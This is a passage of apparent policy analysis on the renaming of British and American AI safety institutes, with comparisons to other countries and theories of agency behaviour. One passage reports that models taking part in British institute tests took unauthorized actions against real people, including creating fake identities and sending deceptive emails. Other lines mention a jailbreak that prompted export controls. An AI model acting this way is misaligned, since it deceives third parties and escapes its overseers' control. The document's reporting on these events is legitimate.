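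The restrictions ended on 8 July, and the model went on general sale the next day. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. Lutnick reportedly wanted every agency to approve the model first, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Kessler was more candid at the July hearing when asked what would make the next developer come forward. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in Trump's order.

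OpenAI held daily technical discussions with the government during the delay. Nobody has said publicly what the center found or whether its findings decided the date. Transformer reports that the center was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model.

### An unpublished framework

On 4 August, White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to present the voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June. The companies that attended agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the text, so outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed sources in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

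According to those sources, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials did not clearly define either condition. A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible. Several officials, rather than a single agency, run the review. Transformer had reported in the summer that the center would play a "crucial" role in the new standards, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did without the text.

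One reported term went further than the export controls by limiting the access of the developer's own employees to a submitted model, which would stay in a high-security environment during the review. AI companies use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so this could briefly slow development as well as release. A company could avoid the delay by not submitting the model, though Kessler's warning gave it a reason to reconsider.

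The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones the center publicly tests. Chinese developers would have little reason to join a voluntary American review anyway. Smaller American developers complained that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

The secrecy drew criticism from people who disagree about most AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public would not work if only technology companies could read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. All three would have had less reason to object if the center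 had run the reviews and published its methods.

### Self-policing, and a line to the White House

By September the public was worried about AI systems that escaped their makers' control. In July, according to Nolan, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during tests at the British institute. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, but it had not asked them to create fake identities or send deceptive emails.

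Trump's response was much milder than in June. On 29 September, the day he ordered agencies to say "super intelligence", the White House presented a voluntary accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. As part of the accord, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press found in its November story for ABC News that the administration had not said how it would check whether they complied.

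The government's responses in June and September help show what "security" had come to mean. In June, officials used export law against Mythos 5 because they feared that foreign spies would misuse it. In September, after the same model had acted against its testers' intentions, the government left the problem to developers. Export law is poorly suited to loss of control, since a model can escape control without any foreigner using it. But officials had also left loss of control out of the June order's review, where they were free to include it.

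On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He put it under the Director of National Intelligence, so another body outside the Commerce Department now had a part in AI policy. In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks.

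In October, Reuters reported in a headline that the center's officials were moving to the White House. By November the administration had asked them to report informally to an office there, though the center legally remained part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the arrangement.

An informal arrangement is hard for Congress to oversee because no published document sets out who may see a test result first or ask for changes to it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could serve the public. But direct access to the White House could also fix the main weakness the center showed in June, when White House officials and cabinet secretaries made the decisions and the center's staff worked out the technical details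 afterward.

### A working brake or a bypassed center

A supporter of the renaming can call these events a success. Treating dangerous AI as a matter of national security gave the administration a reason to act, and it found a law that let it do so within hours. The president, who had revoked Biden's AI order, took a step that Biden never took. The government's testers then told Anthropic to improve its safeguards, and officials examined the next model with similar abilities before it reached the public.

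This reading does not easily explain the events before 12 June. The government knew the release date and had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet it raised no objection until the day after Jassy's call. It then removed a model over a weakness that other models shared, and left those models on sale. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set. That may be true of the models' full abilities, but it does not explain why this jailbreak was so dangerous. The power to act also did not come from the renaming. Lutnick used a 2018 law that a different part of his department administers, and he could have used it even if the center had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

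Transformer argues the opposite, that the administration sidelined the center. It reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, but that the center's results had little influence on what followed. In this account, the outcome depended on which officials and business leaders the president listened to. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

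Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing, was openly competing with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favor, and the confrontation with Anthropic restored his standing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had fought the company for months, publicly celebrated the controls.

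Personal influence is a poor explanation for how officials treated OpenAI. Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, while Amodei sat across the room, but a week later officials also asked OpenAI to wait before releasing GPT-5.6 freely. A source told Axios this was because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Officials gave Anthropic a legal order rather than a request, which might reflect favoritism toward OpenAI, or only the fact that OpenAI agreed to wait.

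The NSA had wanted export controls before Amazon found the jailbreak, so Jassy's phone call probably brought forward a decision that security officials already favored. The center also seems to have had some influence, since its verdict on Anthropic's first fixes delayed the models' return.

The evidence suggests that the center had little say in whether to restrict a model but some say in the conditions for its return. That conclusion rests heavily on one unnamed official's account of the June talks and on Anthropic's description of the center's findings. Kessler testified on the record that assessments happen at the center, but he did not reveal what its assessment was.

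## Other countries' institutes and the international network

Several other governments set up bodies to study the dangers of advanced AI in 2024 and early 2025. They face the same international competition as Britain and the United States but have different domestic politics, so they offer a rough test of whether competition explains the two renamings. Most still have "safety" in their names, but the international network that connects them dropped the word from its name in December 2025.

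### Seven bodies, no new names

| Body | Founded | Parent | Stated purpose | Changes since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Advance the science of AI safety so that governments can act on the risks | Same name in July 2026; more money promised |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Economy ministry and Digital Agency | Support the safe and secure use of AI | Same name in July 2026; plan to double its staff |
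| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Study AI risks, including misuse and loss of control | No new name known; basis in law since January 2026 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with a university as host | Fill gaps in the science of AI safety | Same name in July 2026 |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Research on safe AI suited to Indian conditions | No new name known |
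| National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA, France) | January 2025 | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat, and the economy ministry | Evaluate models and study risks to national security | Same name in July 2026 |
| European AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models | No new name known |

The current names are most certain for the institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and France. The Canadian and Japanese institutes use their names on their own websites, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the names of the other two. Five of the seven names contain "safety", and there is no sign that any of these governments has removed the word.

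The French institute's name is not evidence of a focus on either safety or security, because French speakers use *sécurité* for both. Canada's institute, for example, has "safety" in its English name and *sécurité* in its French one. The European office never had "safety" or "security" in its name.

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Japan, Canada and Singapore therefore copied the British institute in 2024, but they kept their own institutes' names when Peter Kyle renamed it.

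### Competing with a "safety" institute

Japan opened its institute on 14 February 2024, exactly a year before Kyle's announcement. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), a notice from the economy ministry, describes the institute's job as examining methods of evaluating AI safety. The institute has always dealt with security too. Its July 2026 slides list the defense ministry and the National Police Agency among the 12 participating ministries and agencies (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), and one of its three teams is a security team. Much of its published work consists of guides for businesses on subjects such as red-teaming, data quality and incident response.

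The Japanese government also wants to compete. Its 2024 innovation strategy put "enhancing competitiveness" and ensuring safety under one heading. In a December 2025 draft plan, officials proposed easing the personal data law to help developers train models. The draft also called for "immediately" doubling the institute's staff of about 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. In November 2026 the government was preparing to declare that Japan aimed to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Nippon.com's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

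Canada's ministers have openly argued that a safety institute helps the country compete. The launch notice, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), says that Canada ranked third in the G7 for AI investment per person. In September 2025, officials prepared an answer for the AI minister, Evan Solomon, in case Parliament asked why the institute existed. The answer, in the ministry's *Question Period Note* (2025), was that safety is "critical to building public trust".

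*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, argues that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI, and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in it. The government wanted to raise business use to 60% by 2034 and build "globally competitive Canadian champions", so it promised C$50 million, with no timeframe, to expand research and "transparent evaluations" of models at Canada's AI safety institute. It promised four times as much for using AI to improve health.

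The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute still covers both fraud and loss of control. Its website mentions impersonation as well as systems that may "hinder human oversight". (Its abbreviation, CAISI, is the same as the US center's former one.)

Kyle made nearly the same argument about trust and growth in February 2025, but he changed his institute's name. Competition alone cannot explain the British and American renamings, because Canada and Japan responded to it by expanding institutes that kept "safety" in their names. A change of leader cannot explain them either, because Canada, Japan and South Korea all got new leaders in 2025.

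This comparison is limited because there are only a handful of cases, and competition does not affect them equally. Most of the leading developers are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London, while Canada and Japan are trying to catch up. The EU's office is hard to compare with the others because it enforces binding law, and the Commission can fine developers. France and India had no earlier name to keep, and they chose theirs in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election. But Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute as late as November 2025, which suggests that the word "safety" was still acceptable to a close American ally.

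An institute can also keep its name when its government's priorities change. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argued that liberal democracies in general turned from AI's risks to its benefits in 2025. Its main example was the G7's statement on AI and prosperity that year. It attributed the shift mainly to the Trump administration's influence, but also to geopolitical competition, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success. Canada hosted the summit that produced the statement, and its ministers emphasized prosperity while its safety institute kept its name.

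### From Seoul to San Francisco

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). On 21 May governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on "AI safety science". Germany and Italy signed the statement and were possible members, but neither had joined the network by July 2026.

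The network's members first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. They were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which became chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that they planned to start with the risks of AI-generated content, tests of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems. The launch came with more than $11 million in funding, according to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting.

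The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) uses "AI safety" in each of its four opening paragraphs. The members said they aimed to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". They set four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting results, and including countries at every level of development. They made no binding commitments and qualified most of the plans with "as appropriate".

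### A new name in San Diego

In the first week of December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The British institute announced the changes on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and the British government issued a press release the next day.

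The official reason for the network's new name was vague. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that a draft document used the word "re-focus". The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the same word and links the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Fast progress is a good reason to improve testing, but it does not explain dropping the word "safety". Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress".

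The British government did not say which member proposed the new name. It wrote that the San Diego meeting "confirmed" the change, so the members may have settled it earlier. The United States had the clearest motive, because its commerce secretary had removed "safety" from his own center's name six months before. A neutral name would have made it easier for American officials to stay, and they did. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership among the Trump administration's AI policies, alongside human oversight rules for federal agencies and tests for national security risks. Britain also had a motive, since its institute works closely with the American center. The idea that either country proposed the name is inferred from these motives, and no public document confirms it.

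The network also had a practical reason to change its name. By December 2025, only four of its ten members (Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) had a working body called an AI safety institute. The founders had already allowed for this in 2024, when they described themselves as safety institutes "and government mandated offices". A name based on what the members did would fit all of them better. "Measurement, evaluation and science" describes their joint work but leaves out its purpose, which "AI safety" had described.

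The British and American change of vocabulary spread only to the international network, which the two governments had led. Some members were slow to adopt the network's new name. In July 2026, the Canadian institute's website still called the group the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### What the network has published since

The network's first publication under its new name came in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points the members agreed on. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should check the records for faults, state how uncertain the results are and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also test in several languages, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

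One of the five questions the members left open concerns the network's purpose. It asks whether an evaluation should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, since a public benchmark may only show how capable a model is. In 2024 the members had assumed that they were testing to understand risks. The new position is a reasonable description of the field, but it allows a member to use the same methods to compare the performance of commercial products.

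The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance document. It is for third-party evaluators (testers outside the company that built the model) and covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results, keep records and find faults. It also covers capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools until a model performs as well as it can. A tester who does this badly may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. The guidance builds on a NIST guide to benchmark testing, so the American center still had influence after the United States gave up the chair.

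Three members published papers on the open questions at about the same time.

- Singapore's institute dealt with testing a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone.
- France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test would inform, and which result would change it.
- Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, while withholding details that could help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or get past a model's safeguards.

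The Canadian paper came out on 8 July, a month after reports that the White House had told the US center to stop publishing assessments of models. NIST had announced the network's February principles, including the one on openness, on its website. The network's guidance is voluntary, so the network could not hold the US government to these principles.

The British institute's two accounts of this work use the word "safety" only in the names of institutes. In both, the institute justifies the work by the need for trust and wider adoption of AI. Most of the advice would still help someone looking for dangerous capabilities, so the change of language has mattered less than it might seem to. Neither account includes a joint finding about the risks of a particular model.

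### "Safety and security" in Paris

Governments began using the word "safety" again after the dangerous models of 2026. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) wrote in September that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the Dutch government also published as a diplomatic statement, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and says no state, company or international organization can manage them alone. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, Macron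 said participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the France-hosted meeting online and described both cyberattacks and loss of control as new "security challenges", according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). The Japanese government institute that studies these challenges has "safety" in its name, whereas its British counterpart has "security".

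OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised to have ways to shut down their systems, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked effective enforcement.

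## Why the institutes changed, and how fast

The reasons officials and critics have given for the renamings fall into five groups: pressure from international competition, a change of governing party, an attempt to protect the institutes' work by dropping the word "safety", a decision to keep only the risks that can be measured, and the influence of the AI industry. More than one explanation may be true, and the UK and US governments may have had different reasons. Each explanation resembles an older theory of how governments and agencies behave, which helps identify what would count against it.

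### Competition and the language of threat

Paulo Carvao, who thinks the American renaming put global competitiveness first, wrote in a July 2025 commentary that in governing AI "language is never neutral". Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), makes this idea more precise. They argued that a leader who calls something a security threat performs an act as well as describing it, like "naming a ship", in a phrase quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*. The leader presents an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept measures it would normally reject.

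But the audience has to agree. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, quotes the three theorists' rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Critics complain that the theorists never explained how to recognize acceptance. Some scholars look for a change in policy as evidence. Others distinguish between audiences, since a leader can persuade one but not another. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair had Parliament's formal approval but not the public's moral support.

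If fear of losing to China drove the renamings, we would expect other countries in the same competition to have renamed their institutes too. We would also expect the two governments to have taken exceptional measures after the renamings, or at least to have spent more on competing.

### A new party in power

The Trump administration describes its AI policy as a break with its predecessor's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) claims that he "eliminated" Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" immediately on returning to office. Nextgov treated the center's new name as a further sign of the administration's preference for innovation.

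The political scientist Terry Moe explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) why a new government can often do less than this. People who create an agency know that their opponents will one day hold power, so they try to protect it. According to the notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, they can write its tasks into detailed legislation, hire professionals who resist interference, limit the number of political appointees and give the agency "a safe location in the scheme of government". Opponents want an agency that politicians can influence, and presidents of either party want to control it.

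The founders of the two AI institutes used only some of these protections. They hired specialists, and the Biden administration put its institute inside NIST, a technical agency with support in both parties. But neither government passed a law to protect its institute.

If this explanation is right, renamings should follow changes of governing party and rarely happen otherwise. The new government should also drop the work its opponents valued most. The explanation would be weaker if new governing parties elsewhere left their institutes alone, or if a government cut work its own supporters wanted.

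### Giving up a word to save the work

Nobody has publicly described either renaming as a way to protect the work, though any officials with that motive would have had good reason not to say so. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation came closest when he called the American change a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". In his group's statement, MacKenzie adds that NIST's evaluation of frontier AI "began under the first Trump Administration". That gives the administration generous credit, since ChatGPT came out almost two years after it ended, but it is a useful argument to give a Republican official deciding whether to close the center.

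Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration, offers a theory of this behavior. It argues that much of an agency's power comes from what its audiences believe about its competence and intentions. Scientists, lawmakers, companies and the public judge an agency by different standards, and it often cannot satisfy all of them, so its leaders choose which part of its reputation to display, and to whom.

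If officials dropped the word "safety" to protect the institutes' work, that work should have continued with similar staff and money. But it would also have continued if nobody had planned to cut it. Strong evidence would be a memo or a witness showing that officials dropped the word for that reason, and none has come to light.

### Keeping what can be measured

Both governments presented their institutes as scientific bodies that would give little attention to vague worries. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, Howard Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". In Munich, Kyle described his staff as scientists, not politicians, and said they were not deciding "what counts as bias".

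The sociologist Robert Merton described a less deliberate version of this, which he called the displacement of goals, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An official first follows a rule because it serves some purpose, and after a while treats following the rule as the purpose. Staff at a testing body might design tests for the risks that worry them, then gradually let the tests they have determine which risks they worry about.

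If this explanation is right, the institutes will have kept working on harms that are easy to measure and dropped those that are hard to measure, whether ministers chose this or it happened gradually.

### The companies' influence

Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues most clearly that industry has too much influence on testing, and wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines a related problem at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region. To survive among people who were suspicious of it, the Authority handed much of its farm program to local agricultural colleges and their allies, which Selznick called cooptation. This won the Authority support, but the colleges' allies then shaped its policies, including those on public land.

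The AI institutes depend on developers in a similar way because access is voluntary. According to NIST's slides from March 2026, the American center's agreements provide privileged access to models before and after release, a waiver of the terms of service so that staff may try to break the safeguards, and "confidential sharing of evaluation results". If the companies had captured the institutes, findings that embarrassed the companies should have gone unpublished, and officials should have avoided restricting their products.

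### The British record

In the table, "neutral" means the evidence would look much the same whether or not the explanation were true. The ratings are judgments and do not have equal weight, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Explanation | Official texts | Published work | Money | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International competition | Weakly for | Against | Against | Against |
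| Change of party in London | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Against |
| Saving the work | For | For | For | Neutral |
| Measurable risks | Mixed | Against | Against | Neutral |
| Industry influence | Weakly for | Against | Neutral | Neutral |

Competition is a poor explanation for the change in Britain. Kyle mentioned DeepSeek and democratic "leadership in AI" in Munich, but he gave the institute no competitive task, and the Treasury later gave the institute more new money than it gave the fund that invests in British AI companies. In securitization theory's terms, Kyle made the speech but took no exceptional measure afterward, and he didn't even introduce the compulsory testing he had promised.

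A change of party in London explains even less. Labour is more associated with equality than the Conservatives are, yet it dropped the work on bias that a Conservative government had promised. If Labour had simply wanted to suit its own supporters, it would have had more reason to expand that work.

The change of party in Washington is a better explanation. Kyle announced the new name 25 days after Trump's inauguration and three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, which supports Transformer's claim that Britain wanted to please Trump. But fear of China would also explain the timing, because DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the inauguration. Kyle's assurance about freedom of speech is stronger evidence, since it suited Vance but had nothing to do with Chinese models.

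The evidence best supports the idea that officials gave up the word "safety" to save the work. The UK institute went on studying loss of control and received more money. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the first grant fund created under the new name. The fund offered researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 to prevent misuse, protect critical industries and ensure "oversight and control" of highly capable systems. Ministers justified it by the need for public trust, adoption and growth. People worried about AI safety had wanted this research on control, and only the stated reasons for it had changed.

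Kyle's stated motive was also partly about reputation. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", though he cited no evidence of what the public expected. He may have meant the new name as a tidy label for work he already supported, or he may have been trying to protect that work from American or domestic critics. The record would be the same in either case, so the high rating in the table applies to the pattern, not to anyone's intentions.

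How easily a subject can be measured explains little about what the institute dropped. It dropped bias in language models, for which researchers had been publishing tests for years, and paid outside researchers to work on whether future systems will escape human control, which nobody knows how to measure reliably. Industry influence is also a poor explanation, because in 2026 the institute published findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that no company would want made public. The agreement with Anthropic in the week of the renaming shows that ministers wanted the companies' help, but they had also wanted it in 2023.

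### The American record

| Explanation | Official texts | Published work | Money | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International competition | For | For | Against | Against |
| Change of party in Washington | For | Weakly for | Neutral | Weakly against |
| Saving the work | Mixed | Mixed | Weakly for | Neutral |
| Measurable risks | For | Mixed | Neutral | Neutral |
| Industry influence | For | Weakly for | Neutral | Neutral |

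In the United States, a change of party explains when the institute changed and most of what it dropped. Trump's officials removed work on discrimination and other social harms, which Democrats had added and many Republicans disliked. The best evidence against this explanation comes from South Korea, where the presidency changed parties in June 2025 but the AI safety institute is not known to have been renamed. That institute has had a basis in law since January 2026, the kind of protection Moe described and the American center lacked. But the comparison is only a weak objection, because South Korean politicians had not fought over AI safety as American ones had.

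The White House's claim that Trump "eliminated" Biden's AI policies is also overstated. NIST's March 2026 slides show the center still leading TRAINS, a government taskforce on national security testing that the Biden administration set up in November 2024. Its members included the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. The center was also still developing its tests of agent hijacking, which it first described in January 2025.

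This continuity is the best American evidence that the new name protected the work. The name planned in late May 2025 still contained "safety", and the draft announcement gave the center much the same duties, so somebody in the Commerce Department wanted to keep both the word and the duties. The budget is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* gives the original budget as $10 million in March 2024, which matches the appropriation for fiscal 2026, so on these figures the renaming brought no cut apart from inflation.

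Any protection the new name gave did not last. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the center to stop publishing assessments of models, which intensified an argument in Washington over who should assess powerful AI (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Lutnick had already invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the center jointly in about April, according to a Reuters summary of a report in The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Moe's work would lead us to expect this, because an agency created by an announcement has little defense against a president who wants to run it more closely.

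Competition explains the tasks that Lutnick added and the attention to Chinese models. It does not explain the budget well, because a government that considered measuring China's progress vital could have doubled the center's appropriation for the price of a small research grant program. Securitization theory suggests looking for an exceptional measure, and one came with the export controls of June 2026, but they were imposed on an American company after a jailbreak, not on a rival after a Chinese advance. In 2025 Lutnick had complained that officials imposed regulations "under the guise of national security", accusing his predecessors of roughly what Buzan and colleagues describe. A year later, he used national security to take Anthropic's models off the market.

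The word "demonstrable" supports the idea of a turn to measurable risks, but that turn can't explain why bias disappeared. In 2025 the center calculated how often Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, a test of political slant that would also work on American models. The center's choice of what to measure depended at least partly on what the administration wanted to know.

Merton's less deliberate process may be more relevant. NIST planned roundtables on the barriers to using AI in healthcare, education and finance, and wanted them to lead to evaluation projects by the center "to lower barriers". Evaluation began as a way to find dangers, but these projects would use it to support adoption. They could still help a hospital that needs to know whether a product works.

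Lutnick's description of the center as industry's "primary point of contact" and the lack of published reports about American models suggest industry influence. The center also planned guidelines to help developers stop rivals from distilling their models, which would protect American companies' investments but might also slow the spread of dangerous abilities. But the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two products, which would be odd if the industry as a whole was in charge. Anthropic's rivals may have had more influence than Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that any company asked for the new name.

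The second American renaming came from a general order to replace the word "artificial", so none of the five explanations is needed for it. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump announced the idea while backing self-regulation by industry and promising to keep America's lead over China. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that Trump had entered a debate over whether very powerful AI will lead to utopia or disaster. That may be right about the president, but there is little evidence that it applies to the center, because NIST kept the same six tasks.

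### Counting the days

By the usual counts, the US government took longer than the UK government to rename its institute after founding it, but less time to do so after a change of government, though both comparisons depend on the starting date used.

| Interval | Dates counted | Days | Other reasonable starting or end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, founding to renaming | 2 November 2023 to 14 February 2025 | 470 | 477 from Sunak's speech; 526 from the name "Frontier AI Taskforce"; 662 from the first taskforce announcement |
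| US, founding to renaming | 1 November 2023 to 3 June 2025 | 580 | 582 from Biden's order; about 480 from the first director's appointment; 278 from the first testing agreements |
| UK, new government to renaming | 5 July 2024 to 14 February 2025 | 224 | 225 from the election |
| US, new government to renaming | 20 January to 3 June 2025 | 134 | 210 from the election; 105 from Lutnick's confirmation |
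| US, renaming to wider pre-deployment testing | 3 June 2025 to 5 May 2026 | 336 | 119 to the DeepSeek evaluation; 614 from the first testing agreements |

Kyle's speech came 470 days after 2 November 2023, and Lutnick's statement on the American center came 580 days after 1 November 2023. The first year of each interval had 366 days because 2024 was a leap year, which leaves another 104 days before Kyle's speech and 214 before Lutnick's statement.

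The 110-day difference between the two mostly reflects what counts as "founding". The British institute took over a working taskforce with staff and a chair, while the White House announced a center that did not yet have a director. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, and counting from then gives about 480 days, almost the same as the British figure. Counting from the British taskforce's announcement on 24 April 2023 widens the gap again, but makes the British period the longer one.

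The British body was called the Foundation Model Taskforce for 136 days, the Frontier AI Taskforce for 56 and the AI Safety Institute for 470. It kept the name with "safety" in it much longer than either earlier name.

The 90-day difference after the changes of government is also partly an artifact of when new leaders take office. A British prime minister takes office the day after an election, whereas an American president waits about eleven weeks. Counted from election day, the British renaming took 225 days and the American one 210. A new American administration can use those eleven weeks to plan, so inauguration is not obviously the right day to start counting. But Lutnick had only 105 days between his Senate confirmation and his announcement, less than half of Kyle's time in office before Munich.

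The end date in the American counts is also slightly uncertain. The Commerce Department said Lutnick had "announced his plans to reform" the institute, whereas Kyle told his audience that he was renaming his institute that day. Counting until the center's staff began to use the new name might give a slightly longer period.

The 336 days between the American renaming and wider testing are the hardest interval to interpret, because the sequence suggests that the renaming led to the testing. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions that the center also had to renegotiate its older partnerships to match Lutnick's directives, so the renaming itself may have caused some of the delay. The new agreements also came only a month after Anthropic released Mythos, which gave officials a new reason to want access regardless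 of the center's name.

### Two cases and no rate

The two institutes that changed their names did so after 470 and 580 days, an average of 525 days, or about a year and a half. A fair estimate of how long governments take to rename a safety institute also has to include the institutes that kept their names.

Five other countries had bodies called AI safety institutes, and none was known to have changed its name by July 2026. The seven institutes had kept their original names for a combined total of about 12 years, and two had been renamed, which is one renaming for every six years of an institute's existence. If renamings happened independently and at a constant rate, the usual 95% interval for two events would run from one every 20 months to one every 50 years, which is too wide to be useful.

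Even this interval is too narrow, because it wrongly assumes that the two decisions were independent. The renamings came less than four months apart, and the British government knew what Trump and Vance thought when it made its choice. The governments had also copied one another's institutes from the start. Two linked decisions provide less information than two independent ones, and perhaps little more than one.

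### Quick names and slow work

A minister can rename one of these bodies in a speech, and the American center received its current name within 13 days of Trump's September 2026 order.

Changing an institute's work takes longer than changing its name because tests need specialists, agreements with companies, and months of checking. By FedScoop's dates, the chemistry benchmark DualChem came out about 20 months and two name changes after Scale AI and the center announced their partnership. The British institute published its new research agenda 81 days after Kyle's speech, too soon for its staff to have planned most of that work in response to the new name.

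Officials can have other reasons to leave the work alone. A government that mainly wants to send a signal gets most of the benefit on the day of the announcement, and replacing a working team of scientists would be expensive and would lose the government access. If officials rename an institute to protect its team, they intend the work to stay the same. Moe also thought that the choices people make when they set up an agency usually outlast later ones. Both countries have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names but have so far kept to the early decision to hire people who test frontier models.

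## Whether the change makes halting AI development harder

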